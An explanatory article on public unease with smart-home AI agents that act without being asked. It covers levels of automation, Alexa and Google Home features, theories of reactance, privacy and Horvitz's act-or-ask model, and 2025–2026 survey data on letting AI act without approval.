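# Public unease with AI agents that act unprompted in homes and devices, and how far it limits smart-home automation

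## Commands, rules and systems that decide for themselves

In a smart home, residents can monitor and control the lights, heating, locks, cameras or appliances over a network. For a long time, residents decided nearly everything such a home did by tapping a button in an app, speaking to a smart speaker or writing a rule in advance. Learning thermostats, on sale since the early 2010s, were an exception. Since 2020, Amazon has let its voice assistant switch off lights and lower the heating based on a guess about what the household wants. The newest products use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work out what to do and in what order.

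Many people say they do not want their home to act without asking them first. It is harder to tell how much this unease limits smart-home automation, because a household without a smart thermostat may object to software that acts alone, or may just find the device expensive, unreliable or pointless. Any answer depends on distinguishing between kinds of automation, which range from a timer on a lamp to a program that orders the groceries.

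### Sensors, hubs and clouds

Some devices in a smart home take measurements, such as thermometers, motion detectors, contact sensors on doors and cameras. Others carry out actions, such as lamps, locks and the relay that fires the boiler. Software turns the readings into instructions. It may run on a hub, a box in the home that communicates with the devices directly, or in the cloud, on the maker's servers. Google builds hubs that give residents both local control and remote access. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, relies on the cloud and sends a recording of each spoken request there for processing, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

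Some of the readings are inferences. No sensor measures whether anyone is home, so Google combines signals from devices around the house into a single "home" or "away". According to Amazon's *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?*, Echo speakers and displays detect people by ultrasound, camera, touch on the screen or voice. These inferences can be wrong even when every part works as designed.

The usual way to make the software act on its own is *configured automation*, in which the resident sets a rule in advance, such as "if the front door opens after sunset, turn on the hall light". Amazon calls such a rule a Routine. A spoken phrase can start one, but so can a time of day, an alarm, a barking dog or someone entering a room. Amazon's *What Can You Do with Alexa Routines?* gives a limit of 200 per account.

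### What a language model adds

Writing rules becomes more tedious as people add devices, and older voice assistants help only with precise requests. According to Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, those assistants handle "Turn on the living room lights at 6 p.m." well but struggle with "Make the living room bright after sunset."

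IoTGPT uses a language model to handle vague requests such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep". The model first classifies the request as a command for now, a rule for later or a question about the state of the house. It then uses a list of the home's devices to split the request into small tasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the bedside lamp. Next, it writes each task in the exact commands that Samsung's SmartThings platform accepts, leaving blanks for the numbers, and fills these from stored preferences. If "cool" has meant 22°C on the air conditioner, the software can carry that preference over to a fan. Where it has no evidence of a preference, it uses a cautious value and flags it. The resident can change the plan before anything runs.

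IoTGPT is an *AI agent*, meaning software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the devices and accounts it can reach. It decides how to carry out a request, but it begins only when somebody speaks. Starting an action and choosing how to do it are separate, and a design can automate either one without the other, as with a timer, which starts by itself but makes no choices.

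Letting a system decide how to carry out a request introduces errors of its own. A language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, and Yu and colleagues describe plans that lower the blinds in a room without smart blinds, or put an air conditioner into a mode it lacks. They address these errors with technical measures and a single review by the resident at the end. Such systems can also be slow. In their tests, one earlier agent took up to 151 seconds on a simple instruction.

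### One late evening, seven ways

Suppose a family of four normally gets home at six, but on a Thursday in November a train delay keeps them all out until half past eight. The house is at 16°C, they like it at 20°C, and the porch is dark. Whether and when the heating and porch light come on depends on how much the software can do on its own.

With a *direct command*, a device changes only when someone tells it to. At eight, on the train, the mother opens the app, sets the heating to 20°C and turns on the porch light. She decides what changes and when. If she forgets, the family comes home to a cold, dark house.

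Suppose that in September the father wrote two *configured rules*, one to turn up the heating at half past five on weekdays and one to turn on the porch light at sunset. Both run on time, and the boiler warms an empty house for three hours. He did decide this, but two months earlier and without this Thursday in mind.

A thermostat can produce the same result with no rule at all. After logging that somebody turns the heating up at about half past five on most weekdays, it starts doing so itself. A lighting system might do the same for the porch. This is *learned automation*, behaviour the system works out from the resident's past actions rather than from a written rule. The thermostat's designers decided to treat the pattern as an instruction, although nobody in the house had chosen that time for it. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026), a study of AI at work, draws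 on research by Kraus and colleagues to distinguish systems that act on preferences a user has stated from systems that act on data they have gathered. People find the second kind much harder to understand, partly because they may not know they have the habit.

When software makes a *suggestion*, it chooses what to raise and when, but leaves any change to the user. At twenty-five past five, it messages the father that the house looks empty and the heating is about to come on. To stop the heating, he has to open the app and change the schedule. If he doesn't see the message, the boiler fires as usual.

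*Action after approval* saves him that work. Before acting, the system sends the resident a question, called an *approval prompt*, such as "Keep the heating low and the porch light off until you start for home?" The father can answer with one tap. The software chooses what to propose and when to ask, and he decides whether it happens. It matters a good deal how the designer handles an unanswered prompt, because treating silence as "no" leaves the old schedule running, while treating it as "yes" produces something close to the next step.

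In *action followed by a report*, the system decides what to do and when, and tells the family afterwards. For example, it delays the heating without asking, raises the temperature just before eight, when the family's phones start moving towards home, turns on the porch light at a quarter past, and sends a message listing what it did. The family can still make an *override*, which is a resident's reversal of something the system did, if they read the message in time.

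With *silent action*, the system heats the house and lights the porch on the same evening but doesn't send the message. The family may not realise what the system is doing until it makes a mistake, such as classing the house as empty when a grandmother without a smartphone is upstairs. She is a *bystander*, meaning someone in the home who did not install the system and may have no access to its settings, such as a guest, child or cleaner.

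An *unprompted action* is a change the system makes without a resident commanding it at that moment or having set a rule for it. The last two versions of the evening qualify. The learned schedule does too, and it comes earlier in the order only because it copies what the family already did. The approved action does not qualify, because the father agreed to it.

Researchers use coarser scales. Ghosh and colleagues describe a scale by Meurisch and colleagues that has three classes. Reactive systems wait for a user's input, proactive ones alert or recommend but leave the action to the user, and autonomous ones act without confirmation. Kraus and colleagues used four levels: none, notification, suggestion and intervention. These scales suit single functions better than whole products. For example, Ghosh and colleagues give Alexa as an example of a reactive system, although Amazon has let it act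 unasked for years.

Specialists do not use the word "proactive" consistently. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a four-page proposal for a workshop at a computer graphics and interaction conference in June 2026, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers and companies apply it both to reminders and to systems that act on a user's goals. They prefer a definition from organisational psychology, in which proactive behaviour is self-initiated and aims to change a future situation. Their second complaint matters more for judging evidence of unease. The standard questionnaires for rating software have been validated only on systems that wait for commands, so they tend to miss the timing of an unrequested action and whether the user feels any control over it. The proposal also states that users typically prefer to keep control and to start with a system that takes little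 initiative and can take more as it becomes familiar. It cites only a 2008 study on trust in adaptive software agents for this, which is weak evidence for a claim about homes.

### Where the boundary blurs

Residents often cannot tell an action that follows a rule from one the system takes unprompted. Amazon's Occupancy Routines, for example, can turn off the lights after about seven minutes without a sign of anyone in the room. The person who set up that rule may have forgotten it months later, and a visitor has no way of knowing it exists. To either of them, sitting still with a book, the lights seem to go out for no reason. *Perceived control* can therefore be low even in a house where every action follows a resident's own rule. The term means how far a person feels able to decide and change what the system does, whatever the settings allow.

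Makers' defaults also complicate this. A feature is *opt-in* if it stays off until the user turns it on, and *opt-out* if it is on until the user turns it off. Alexa's automatic grouping is opt-out. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?* describes how the assistant sorts devices into groups by their names or by how the household uses them together. A resident who switches off "the living room" gives a direct command, but the software may already have determined which plugs that command covers. A maker and a customer can disagree in good faith about whether leaving a default alone counts as choosing it.

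A goal leaves more for the system to decide than a command or a rule does. In September 2020 Amazon presented energy features for device makers, and its *Build a More Proactive and Intelligent Smart Home with Alexa* (2020) gives the example of Alexa lowering the thermostat when it infers that the customer is out. A household that asks for lower bills has agreed to the goal, but not to each way of reaching it. On the November evening, that goal would justify holding the heating back until the family is on its way, but also leaving the porch light off altogether, which nobody wanted but nobody had ruled out.

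Language models also blur the line between rules and systems that decide for themselves, by making rules less exact. On 27 May 2026, Google (2026) released automations that start when a camera detects an event the resident has described in ordinary words, such as "Raccoon near trash bin" or "Car door left open". This is configured automation because the resident wrote the rule, but a model determines each time whether the animal by the bin is a raccoon. Google advises customers to describe only things the camera can clearly see.

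Some industry figures have the same problem. Amazon (2022) said Alexa starts more than 30% of smart-home interactions "without you saying anything". In *Alexa Unleashes Personalized Routines, AI Storytelling for Kids* (2022), *Voicebot* reported another Amazon figure, that around 90% of daily Routines start by themselves. The first figure combines Routines with features that act on inference, and the second covers only Routines. Both would count a porch light that comes on at sunset because a resident set it to, so neither measures how much unprompted action people accept.

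### What Alexa and Google Home do unasked

Amazon's main feature of this kind is Hunches, which began in the United States in 2018 as a prompt. If someone said "Goodnight" while a lamp was still on, Alexa offered to turn it off and waited for a reply or a tap, according to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*. Amazon then let customers drop the confirmation. In December 2020, Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) gave device makers a way to coordinate with the feature, so that a thermostat's own schedule and Alexa would not both control the heating and the customer could see which one was controlling it.

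Alexa's Hunch suggestions are on by default, according to Amazon's undated help page *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Automatic actions are opt-in, and Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* lists lights, plugs and switches, and groups as categories the customer can select. Heating has a separate setting, and once a customer turns it on, Alexa changes the temperature when it infers that the household is asleep or out, according to Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches*.

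Alexa+, the generative AI version of Alexa, has gained more freedom to choose how to carry out a request than to act unprompted. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (23 July 2026) describes a customer who mentions a muddy football shirt with a cold-wash label, and Alexa+ picks one of a washing machine's 30 cycles. The assistant can also learn preferences and suggest Routines, such as starting the coffee when the morning alarm sounds. If the customer accepts, the suggestion becomes a configured rule that the software drafted.

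Google replaced the older Assistant on its home devices with Gemini for Home, which entered early access in October 2025, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google (2026) described a home that "doesn't just wait for a command". But in its release notes for May and early June 2026, Gemini mostly answers questions, carries out spoken requests and runs rules. Automatic control is found chiefly in the Nest thermostats, which can use the outdoor temperature to decide how to heat or cool the home. On 11 May, Google added a one-tap override that pauses this automatic control without changing the long-term settings.

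The larger change came on 16 September 2026, when Google opened Google Home to other companies' agents. They connect through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking AI programs to outside tools and data. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can reach every device and its event history but cannot unlock doors. Early access is limited to American subscribers to a $20-a-month plan, who must create a project on Google's cloud platform to set it up. Google warns in its instructions of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. How much an agent does unasked therefore depends largely on its maker and whoever configured it. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a similar link, which lets apps such as Claude or ChatGPT operate a house through that open-source home-control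 software. Only administrators can use the widest set of tools, which can perform any action.

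## Theories of why unrequested action disturbs people

On the November evening with the delayed train, the father might be annoyed even if a system acting unprompted got everything right, warming the house before the family arrived, turning on the porch light and using less gas than usual. Social psychologists, computer scientists and a philosopher of privacy have proposed theories that would explain his annoyance, all of them older than the smart speaker. They disagree about the remedy, which could be asking him first, giving him a reason, not using his phone's location, or guessing better.

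### Losing the choice

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people resist when something takes away a choice they thought was theirs. He called the urge to get the choice back *psychological reactance*. In *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) trace the theory to two assumptions, that people believe they are free to do certain things and that they often want to restore a freedom when something threatens or removes it. A behaviour counts as a freedom only if the person knows about it and feels able to do it.

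The simplest way to restore a threatened freedom is to do the forbidden thing, which Brehm called the boomerang effect. When the United States raised its drinking age from 18 to 21, for example, college students who were newly under age drank more. People may also encourage others to do the forbidden thing, turn hostile towards whoever threatened the freedom, or start to find the lost option more attractive.

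A good outcome does not prevent reactance. Rosenberg and colleagues note that even a favour can arouse it if the recipient feels pressed to return the favour. The father might therefore turn the heating up from the train, wasting gas he would have been glad to save, because the decision to save it was not his. His youngest child has never touched the thermostat, so has no freedom to control the heating that could be lost. A guest may not expect to control the heating either, but probably does expect to control the bathroom light.

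The theory also makes it harder to judge how people feel from what they leave switched on. People who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom may stop resisting and feel defeated, a state that Rosenberg and colleagues compare to learned helplessness, in which people accept that nothing they do will help. A household that tries three times to stop its lights switching themselves off, and then lets them, may be resigned rather than content.

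In *Don't touch that dial*, Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023) tested the theory on an imaginary smart thermostat. They asked 500 American adults for their usual temperature range on a cold winter day, then showed each of them a phone notification about a new setting. Each notification used the word "might", "has", "will" or "must". The new temperature was either the midpoint of the person's range or two degrees below the bottom. About half the participants also saw a line giving the outdoor temperature, humidity and wind speed.

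People who read "must" felt the greatest threat to their freedom, averaging 3.03 on a five-point scale against 2.21 for "might". Settings outside the preferred range caused more anger and negative thoughts, and the weather line reduced both. Among people offered a temperature that was too cold, stated willingness to accept the change averaged 2.82 out of 5 without the weather line and 3.46 with it. Among those offered a temperature within their range, it averaged about 3.7 either way.

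Some of the results fit less well. "Must" made people feel worse but no less willing to accept the setting. "Has", which reports a change the thermostat has already made without asking, caused no more reactance than "might". Heatherly and colleagues had expected this, because earlier research suggests that people may not try to regain a freedom they have clearly lost. But a resident who reads that the thermostat has changed can still turn it back, so it is odd to treat that freedom as lost. The experiment was also mild, since nobody got cold and average anger stayed below 2.4 out of 5 in all sixteen groups. The thermostat appeared as a humanoid character, which may itself have raised reactance. Heatherly and colleagues suggest that people might override a setting merely to reassert control, but their participants had no device to override, so the experiment could not test this.

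Most other evidence for reactance comes from studies of messages. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports a web experiment with 955 people in which the sequence Brehm proposed, a perceived threat followed by reactance, explained the data better than the alternatives. How reactance affects persuasion is less settled. Because earlier studies disagreed, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Words that trigger*, of 35 health-communication studies with 10,658 participants. A thermostat that lowers the heating does not deliver a persuasive message, so these findings support the theory in general more than its application to homes. Research on shopping defaults is a little more relevant, because an opt-out feature in a smart home is also a default. *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a 2026 paper on green products, reports that customers may resist a preselected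 option if they attribute it to the firm's pursuit of profit, and that giving a reason for the default reduces their reactance.

### Explaining and correcting

Reactance theory attributes the unease to who made the decision. Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, computer scientists at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, looked instead at whether people could understand the result and change it. *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) discusses "context-aware" systems, which act on what sensors detect about people and their surroundings. By *intelligibility*, Bellotti and Edwards meant that such a system must be able to show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Their *accountability* mainly concerns people, so a system that shares one person's information with another, or lets one person's actions affect another, must make clear who is doing what.

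Their main example is a thermostat. A heating system can measure the temperature, but it cannot tell when a room is too hot. Someone back from a jog may find her usual setting stifling, and two people in the same house may want different temperatures. A thermostat on the wall lets them change the setting, and its display helps them diagnose faults. If the room is hot but the display shows a sensible target, something is broken. If the thermostat is hidden or does not show its setting, the heating might run perfectly from an engineer's point of view, yet the people living with it could not get it to do what they want.

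Bellotti and Edwards found a similar problem in Microsoft Word, whose AutoCorrect feature infuriated most people they knew. They blamed this partly on the changes the program made, but mainly on how hard it was to stop or reverse them. They concluded that the right amount of control depends on how much doubt there is about what the person wants. If there is only slight doubt, the system can act, as long as the person can easily correct it. If there is significant doubt, the system should ask for confirmation, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices.

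On this account, a heating system that acts unasked should cause the father little trouble if it displays its reason and lets him override it with one turn of the dial. Under reactance theory, he still has something to resent, because the system has taken the decision away from him. The theories also disagree about a rule he wrote in September and has forgotten. Reactance theory predicts little unease because the rule has not limited his freedom, while the other account predicts more because he may have no idea why the boiler is firing in an empty house. The weather line in Heatherly and colleagues' experiment fits both theories. It made the change easier to understand, but Brehm also argued that people rarely react against a loss they know to be temporary and exceptional. The line was also a weak reason, since it did not explain why the thermostat had chosen a lower temperature.

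Two incidents that Bellotti and Edwards describe suggest that intelligibility can make people uncomfortable. At a Xerox laboratory in Europe, a system called PEPYS upset people by recording researchers' activities, and often misinterpreting them, without giving them any feedback. One of the two authors was surprised to learn that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it. At Apple, the feedback itself upset people. A system played sounds when colleagues opened folders that employees had chosen to share. Some employees were disturbed by how often strangers looked, and a few felt invaded. A home that reported everything it inferred might make its residents more uneasy, at least for a while.

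Bellotti and Edwards went further and argued that software often cannot sense or infer the human side of a situation, so it should defer to people. *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, made a similar argument. A phone might detect that it is lying still in a dark, noisy place, but a person knows that they are at the theatre and when to clap. This part of the case is weaker now, because language models like the one behind Google's camera automations can combine such cues far better than any program could in 2001.

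Software might work out that a jogger has been running but not what she wants. She may want a cooler room, or she may be about to take a hot shower and want the heating left alone. When two people want different temperatures, there is no single correct setting for the software to infer. Yu and colleagues also found that the same request to a language model can produce different plans on different days, which makes the system's actions harder to understand.

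### Homes that nobody designed

Some unrequested actions don't involve a device guessing what anybody wants. Edwards and Grinter (2001), in *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing*, imagine a couple who come downstairs at the weekend, turn on the radio and hear nothing. Their neighbours have just bought wireless speakers, which connected themselves to the nearest source of sound, the couple's stereo, when first switched on. The neighbours wake abruptly to a radio programme about car repairs, although every device has done what its maker intended.

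Edwards and Grinter call a home "accidentally" smart when its residents buy devices one at a time from different makers and the devices then interact in ways that nobody planned. Researchers, by contrast, build laboratory homes as a single system. Wires used to show people what was connected to what. Without them, residents have to form their own idea of what can connect, how far signals reach and whether walls make any difference. When something goes wrong, residents have to find the cause themselves.

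Homes don't have systems administrators as offices do, and many householders won't even do their own plumbing or wiring. Edwards and Grinter hoped that designers might copy appliances, which do one job and seldom break, or the telephone network, which keeps the complicated parts outside the house. Neither approach would remove the work of administration altogether, because only the residents know how they use their devices. In *The Work to Make a Home Network Work*, Grinter, Edwards and colleagues (2005) found that households with complex networks of computers and audio-visual equipment needed significant effort to set them up and live with them. The person who does this work learns something about how the home behaves that a bystander does not.

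Inference adds to these difficulties because each step can depend on the one before. In an example from Edwards and Grinter, a system might infer from an electronic badge that its owner is in a room, conclude from several badges that a meeting is under way, assume that the people there want to share their notes, and then share them. If someone has left a badge on a desk, the first inference is wrong, but the error does little harm until the system acts on it. Edwards and Grinter suggest abandoning functions that would need complete knowledge of human intentions. For other functions to be predictable, they say, residents must know what the system will do in a given situation, know how it detects that situation, and be able to override it.

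The family's heating can meet the first condition and fail the second. Everyone knows that it comes on only when somebody is coming home, but nobody has told the grandmother, who has no smartphone, that it locates people by their phones. When she is upstairs in a cold bedroom, she can tell that the system has registered the house as empty, but she doesn't know why.

If Edwards and Grinter are right, trouble should increase with the number of devices and makers in a house, more or less regardless of how clever any single device is. One learning thermostat might disturb a family less than ten simple gadgets with five apps. In surveys and interviews, people who have given up on such a house may say they have lost control when they mean that the devices are unreliable and they cannot fix them. Better engineering could resolve that complaint without taking any decisions away from the software.

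### What an action gives away

The heating system could delay the boiler only because it had data showing that the house was empty and that the family's phones had begun to move. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, the problem lies in the system having that information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) tries to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have not hidden anything. It argues that every setting, even a street, has norms about information. Norms of appropriateness govern what kind of information belongs in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where it may go from there. Nissenbaum calls respecting both *contextual integrity*. In a medical setting, for example, it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part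 2)*).

This differs from the familiar idea that privacy means control over information about oneself. The lawyer Charles Fried proposed that idea, and Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list it among rival definitions. A patient whose doctor sends her notes to a specialist gives up some control over them, but the notes have gone where everyone would expect.

Seymour (2020), in *A Design Philosophy for Agents in the Smart Home*, applies the theory to homes. In his summary, whether a flow of data is acceptable depends on who the data is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is and how it travels. The father may be happy for his phone to send his location to a map, but not to the company that makes his thermostat. Seymour adds that people cannot judge a flow they do not know about. An unrequested action is one way they find out, because if the boiler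 comes on whenever his train leaves the station, the father can work out what data the system must have about him.

If the unease comes from breaches of the norms Nissenbaum describes for personal information, asking first would not help much. A message that reads "You seem to be asleep. Shall I turn the heating down?" reveals the inference as clearly as turning the heating down would. Under reactance theory, the same message solves most of the problem, because the resident still makes the decision. A thermostat that adjusts itself to the weather outside without asking could provoke reactance, but it breaches none of Nissenbaum's norms because it uses no personal information. A system that watches the household but takes no action may breach several of them without disturbing anybody.

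Contextual integrity works best where norms are well established, as they are in medicine. Thermostats that detect when people sleep are too new for that, and members of one family may expect different things. A mother may think it obvious that the heating should respond to her teenager's phone, while the teenager may be appalled. The theory is also about information, so it is harder to apply to actions. Nissenbaum (2007) lists its key elements as contexts, informational norms, appropriateness, roles and principles, none of which covers what a machine does with the information it has. The theory can explain why an otherwise welcome action makes someone feel watched, but it does little to explain why people mind a machine deciding for them.

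### Acting, asking or staying still

The best-known rule for when software should act comes from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presented it in 2026 as the foundational framework for proactive systems. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates the rule with LookOut, a program that monitored a person reading email and tried to help with appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the reader wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the reader, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

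A simplified version of the rule needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the person wants the action, *b* the benefit if they do, *c* the cost of acting when they do not, and *a* the cost of being asked. The expected values are then:

- acting: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- asking: *pb* − *a*
- doing nothing: 0

If *p* is the probability that a person wants an action, *b* is its benefit when wanted, *c* is its harm when unwanted, and *a* is the burden of being asked, then asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*. Acting without asking is better than asking when the expected harm of a mistake, (1 − *p*)*c*, is less than *a*, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − *a*/*c*.

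Suppose a system is considering whether to turn off a lamp. As an illustration, let turning it off be worth 1 if the user wants it off (*b* = 1) and −4 if not (*c* = 4), and let asking first subtract 0.2 (*a* = 0.2). If the probability *p* that the user wants it off is 0.1, the system should do nothing. At *p* = 0.9, acting is worth 0.5 and asking 0.7, so it should ask. At *p* = 0.97, acting is worth 0.85 and asking 0.77, so it should act. With these values, it should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.95 and act above that. If it had no way to ask, it should act whenever *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), or 0.8, so being able to ask raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.8 to 0.95.

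The other rows of the table change one number at a time, keeping *b* at 1.

| Situation | *c* | *a* | Ask when *p* is above | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off a lamp | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| The same lamp, with an easy override | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The same lamp, while the resident is busy | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Unlocking a door | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.996 |
| The lamp, when questions are very unwelcome | 4 | 0.8 | never | 0.8 |

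With the door lock, a mistake is serious enough that even a system that is right 99 times in 100 should ask before acting. In the last row, questions are too annoying to be worth asking. This happens whenever *a* is at least *bc*/(*b* + *c*), and the system should then either act or do nothing.

Horvitz's version is more flexible. It assigns a separate value to each of six outcomes, depending on whether the system acts, asks or does nothing, and whether the person wanted the action. These values change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when somebody is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts, while a person in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help. LookOut let users set the values themselves or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also recommended that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not identify the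 day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, an unsure heating system could warm the house to 18°C rather than 20°C.

Several of these quantities are hard to estimate in a home. The simplified version assumes that people answer. If the father sees only half his prompts, and silence means no, asking at *p* = 0.9 is worth 0.25 rather than 0.7, and acting becomes the better choice. It also treats each question separately, although twenty questions a day at 0.2 each do as much harm as one mistake with the lamp. LookOut served one person reading one inbox, whereas a heating system may be 97% sure of what the father wants and have no information about the grandmother, who will suffer if it is wrong.

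The simplified model's most important omission is people's dislike of losing the decision itself. It values a correct action at *b* whether or not anybody agreed to it, so the only reason to ask is the risk of being wrong. Suppose people also lose an amount *d* whenever the system acts without asking, even if it acts correctly. Acting is then better than asking only when *p* is greater than 1 − (*a* − *d*)/*c*. In the lamp example, a *d* of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.975. Once *d* reaches 0.2, which equals the burden of being asked (*a*), the system should never act unasked, even if it is certain to be right.

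If people object to unprompted action because it goes wrong, their unease should fade as the software improves. But if they object to losing the decision, better predictions will make little difference, and they will still want to be asked, even by a system they know is accurate. Designers can account for this second objection in Horvitz's six values by giving an unrequested success a lower value than an approved one. However, Horvitz assumed that asking before a wanted action is typically worth less than just performing it, which reactance theory gives reason to doubt. Horvitz (2007) later wrote that such decisions should take account of people's preferences about collaboration.

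Designers have begun to treat control as a preference of its own. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proactive assistant that adapts to each user and treats their preferred level of autonomy separately from their preferences about timing, tone and subject. Its example is a user who wants the assistant always to ask before spending more than $50. Horvitz's model can account for that limit without any *d*, because a mistaken purchase costs more as the price rises. But a user who simply wanted to make larger purchases personally would choose the same setting.

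## Surveys on letting AI act without approval

Pollsters have begun asking people whether they would let AI act for them without checking first. In 2025 and 2026, the share who accepted this ranged from 5% to 79%, depending on the country and the question. Most pollsters asked about shopping, money or AI in general, and few asked about lights, locks or heating, so the results are only indirect evidence about smart homes.

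### Britain's 72%

In December 2025, the British polling company YouGov asked UK adults which tasks they would never trust AI with, regardless of circumstances, and 72% chose acting on their behalf without prior approval for each action. YouGov put its questions about AI taking action to 1,187 adults online on 8 December, and its general questions to 1,287 adults on 4 December. In an American version of the survey, 68% said they would never let AI act for them without reviewing each action.

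YouGov also asked how much people trust AI to make decisions or take actions rather than just give information. Its summary of the British results gives the share who trust it as 18%, but the detailed figures are 1% who trust it a lot and 13% somewhat, a total of 14%. Another 60% trust it not much or not at all. The American result was 18%, so someone probably copied that figure into the British summary. The two articles also give identical sample sizes for both days, which is unlikely for separate polls in two countries, so one article may also have the wrong sample sizes.

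Approval "for each action" is a demanding condition. The father who set his boiler to come on at half past five approved a rule, not each firing. He could truthfully say he would never let AI act without approval and still leave his timer on. Acting "on their behalf" could mean dimming a lamp or emptying a savings account, and people had to imagine an example for themselves.

More people ruled out letting AI act without approval in general (72%) than ruled out letting it make financial decisions (64%), handle sensitive personal data (63%) or drive a vehicle without human oversight (62%). The stakes alone don't explain this, since a car can kill someone. Only 42% ruled out letting AI make travel decisions, an item that doesn't mention approval. People may have pictured something alarming when they read the general item, or the lack of approval may itself have bothered them.

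The YouGov poll doesn't show how far better software would reduce the 72%, because it can't separate two objections. Taken literally, "regardless of circumstances" describes people who would want to be asked even by software that never made a mistake, as reactance theory would predict. But the question was about trust, which people often withhold because they expect errors.

### More willing answers

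Kingfisher, which owns the home-improvement chains B&Q and Screwfix, reports in *AI before you buy* (2025) that 28% of UK adults are happy for an AI shopping assistant to make purchases without their permission. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the figure was 52%. Of all those happy with this, 76% would let the assistant spend up to £99. The research firm OnePoll surveyed 2,000 people online for the company between 26 September and 2 October 2025.

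Kingfisher presented the 28% as a sign that trust was moving from recommendations to purchases. The other 72% were unhappy or unsure, the same percentage that YouGov found about ten weeks later. The match is partly coincidence, since Kingfisher asked about shopping and YouGov asked about anything. Still, the two organisations may have found similar public attitudes and presented them differently.

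The consultancy EY surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). Of these, 16% said that in the previous six months they had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. About 10% said they had used an AI agent to buy products, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. The last figure looks high, because few cities had driverless taxis. Some people probably counted driver assistance, and others may have counted an ordinary subscription as AI refilling their cart.

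EY argues that people say they distrust AI but use it anyway. That holds for AI in general, but much less for AI that acts alone. In the countries EY classes as lagging, 77% had used AI and 11% had used AI that acts alone. EY puts Britain in this group, and 11% is close to the 14% of Britons who told YouGov they trust AI to act. Use of AI that acts alone therefore seems to be about as rare as trust in it. These figures can't show that distrust is the cause, since many people may never have had access to such a product.

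EY also described ten situations and asked whether people would prefer AI to act alone, to assist them or to stay out of it. One was a home security system that automatically locks the doors and notifies the authorities of unusual activity. In that case, 30% preferred AI to act alone, 50% wanted it to assist them and 20% would not use AI. Only redeeming discounts (36%) and sorting out customer-service problems (34%) drew more support for AI acting alone.

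Horvitz's model offers a reason why people might give up control over home security. If the resident is asleep or away, waiting for their approval could give a burglar time to get in. A door locked by mistake is also easy to unlock, provided nobody is stuck outside. A call to the police is harder to take back, and because EY put both actions into one scenario, some of the 30% may have wanted the AI to lock the doors but not call the police.

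The result that sounds most favourable to unprompted action comes from the growth consultancy Prophet, whose *The AI-Powered Consumer* reports that two-thirds of consumers want AI that anticipates their needs without being asked. But Prophet's *Personal AI Adoption Rises Sharply, But So Does Concern* (2026) describes what appears to be the same finding as 66% wanting systems that can interpret intent and context without carefully written prompts. The second wording would include people who want software to understand their commands better, such as someone who says "make it cosy" and expects the right lamps to come on.

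About 60% of people in a Prophet survey wanted AI to watch their favourite brands and buy automatically when the price fell, and 53% wanted automatic purchases based on their preferences. The firm surveyed 2,015 people in China, Germany, Singapore, the UK and the US in January and February 2026, all of whom had used an AI tool for personal reasons in the previous six months.

### Users, non-users and volunteers

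Surveys that leave out people who don't use AI can find majority support for letting it act alone when only a minority of the public agrees. In late June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 American citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Of all respondents, 28% would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, compared with 52% of those who used AI tools at least daily and 8% of those who never used them. Using AI may make people more willing to delegate to it, or people who are willing to delegate may take up AI sooner. A single survey can't establish which explanation is right.

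Reader polls are less representative than weighted surveys, because anyone can vote and nobody adjusts the results to match the population. The technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they would give a language model full access to their computer. Horne (2026), in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line*, reports that 43% refused on security grounds and another 27% weren't interested. One in four would agree if access was properly secured, and fewer than 4% had no worries.

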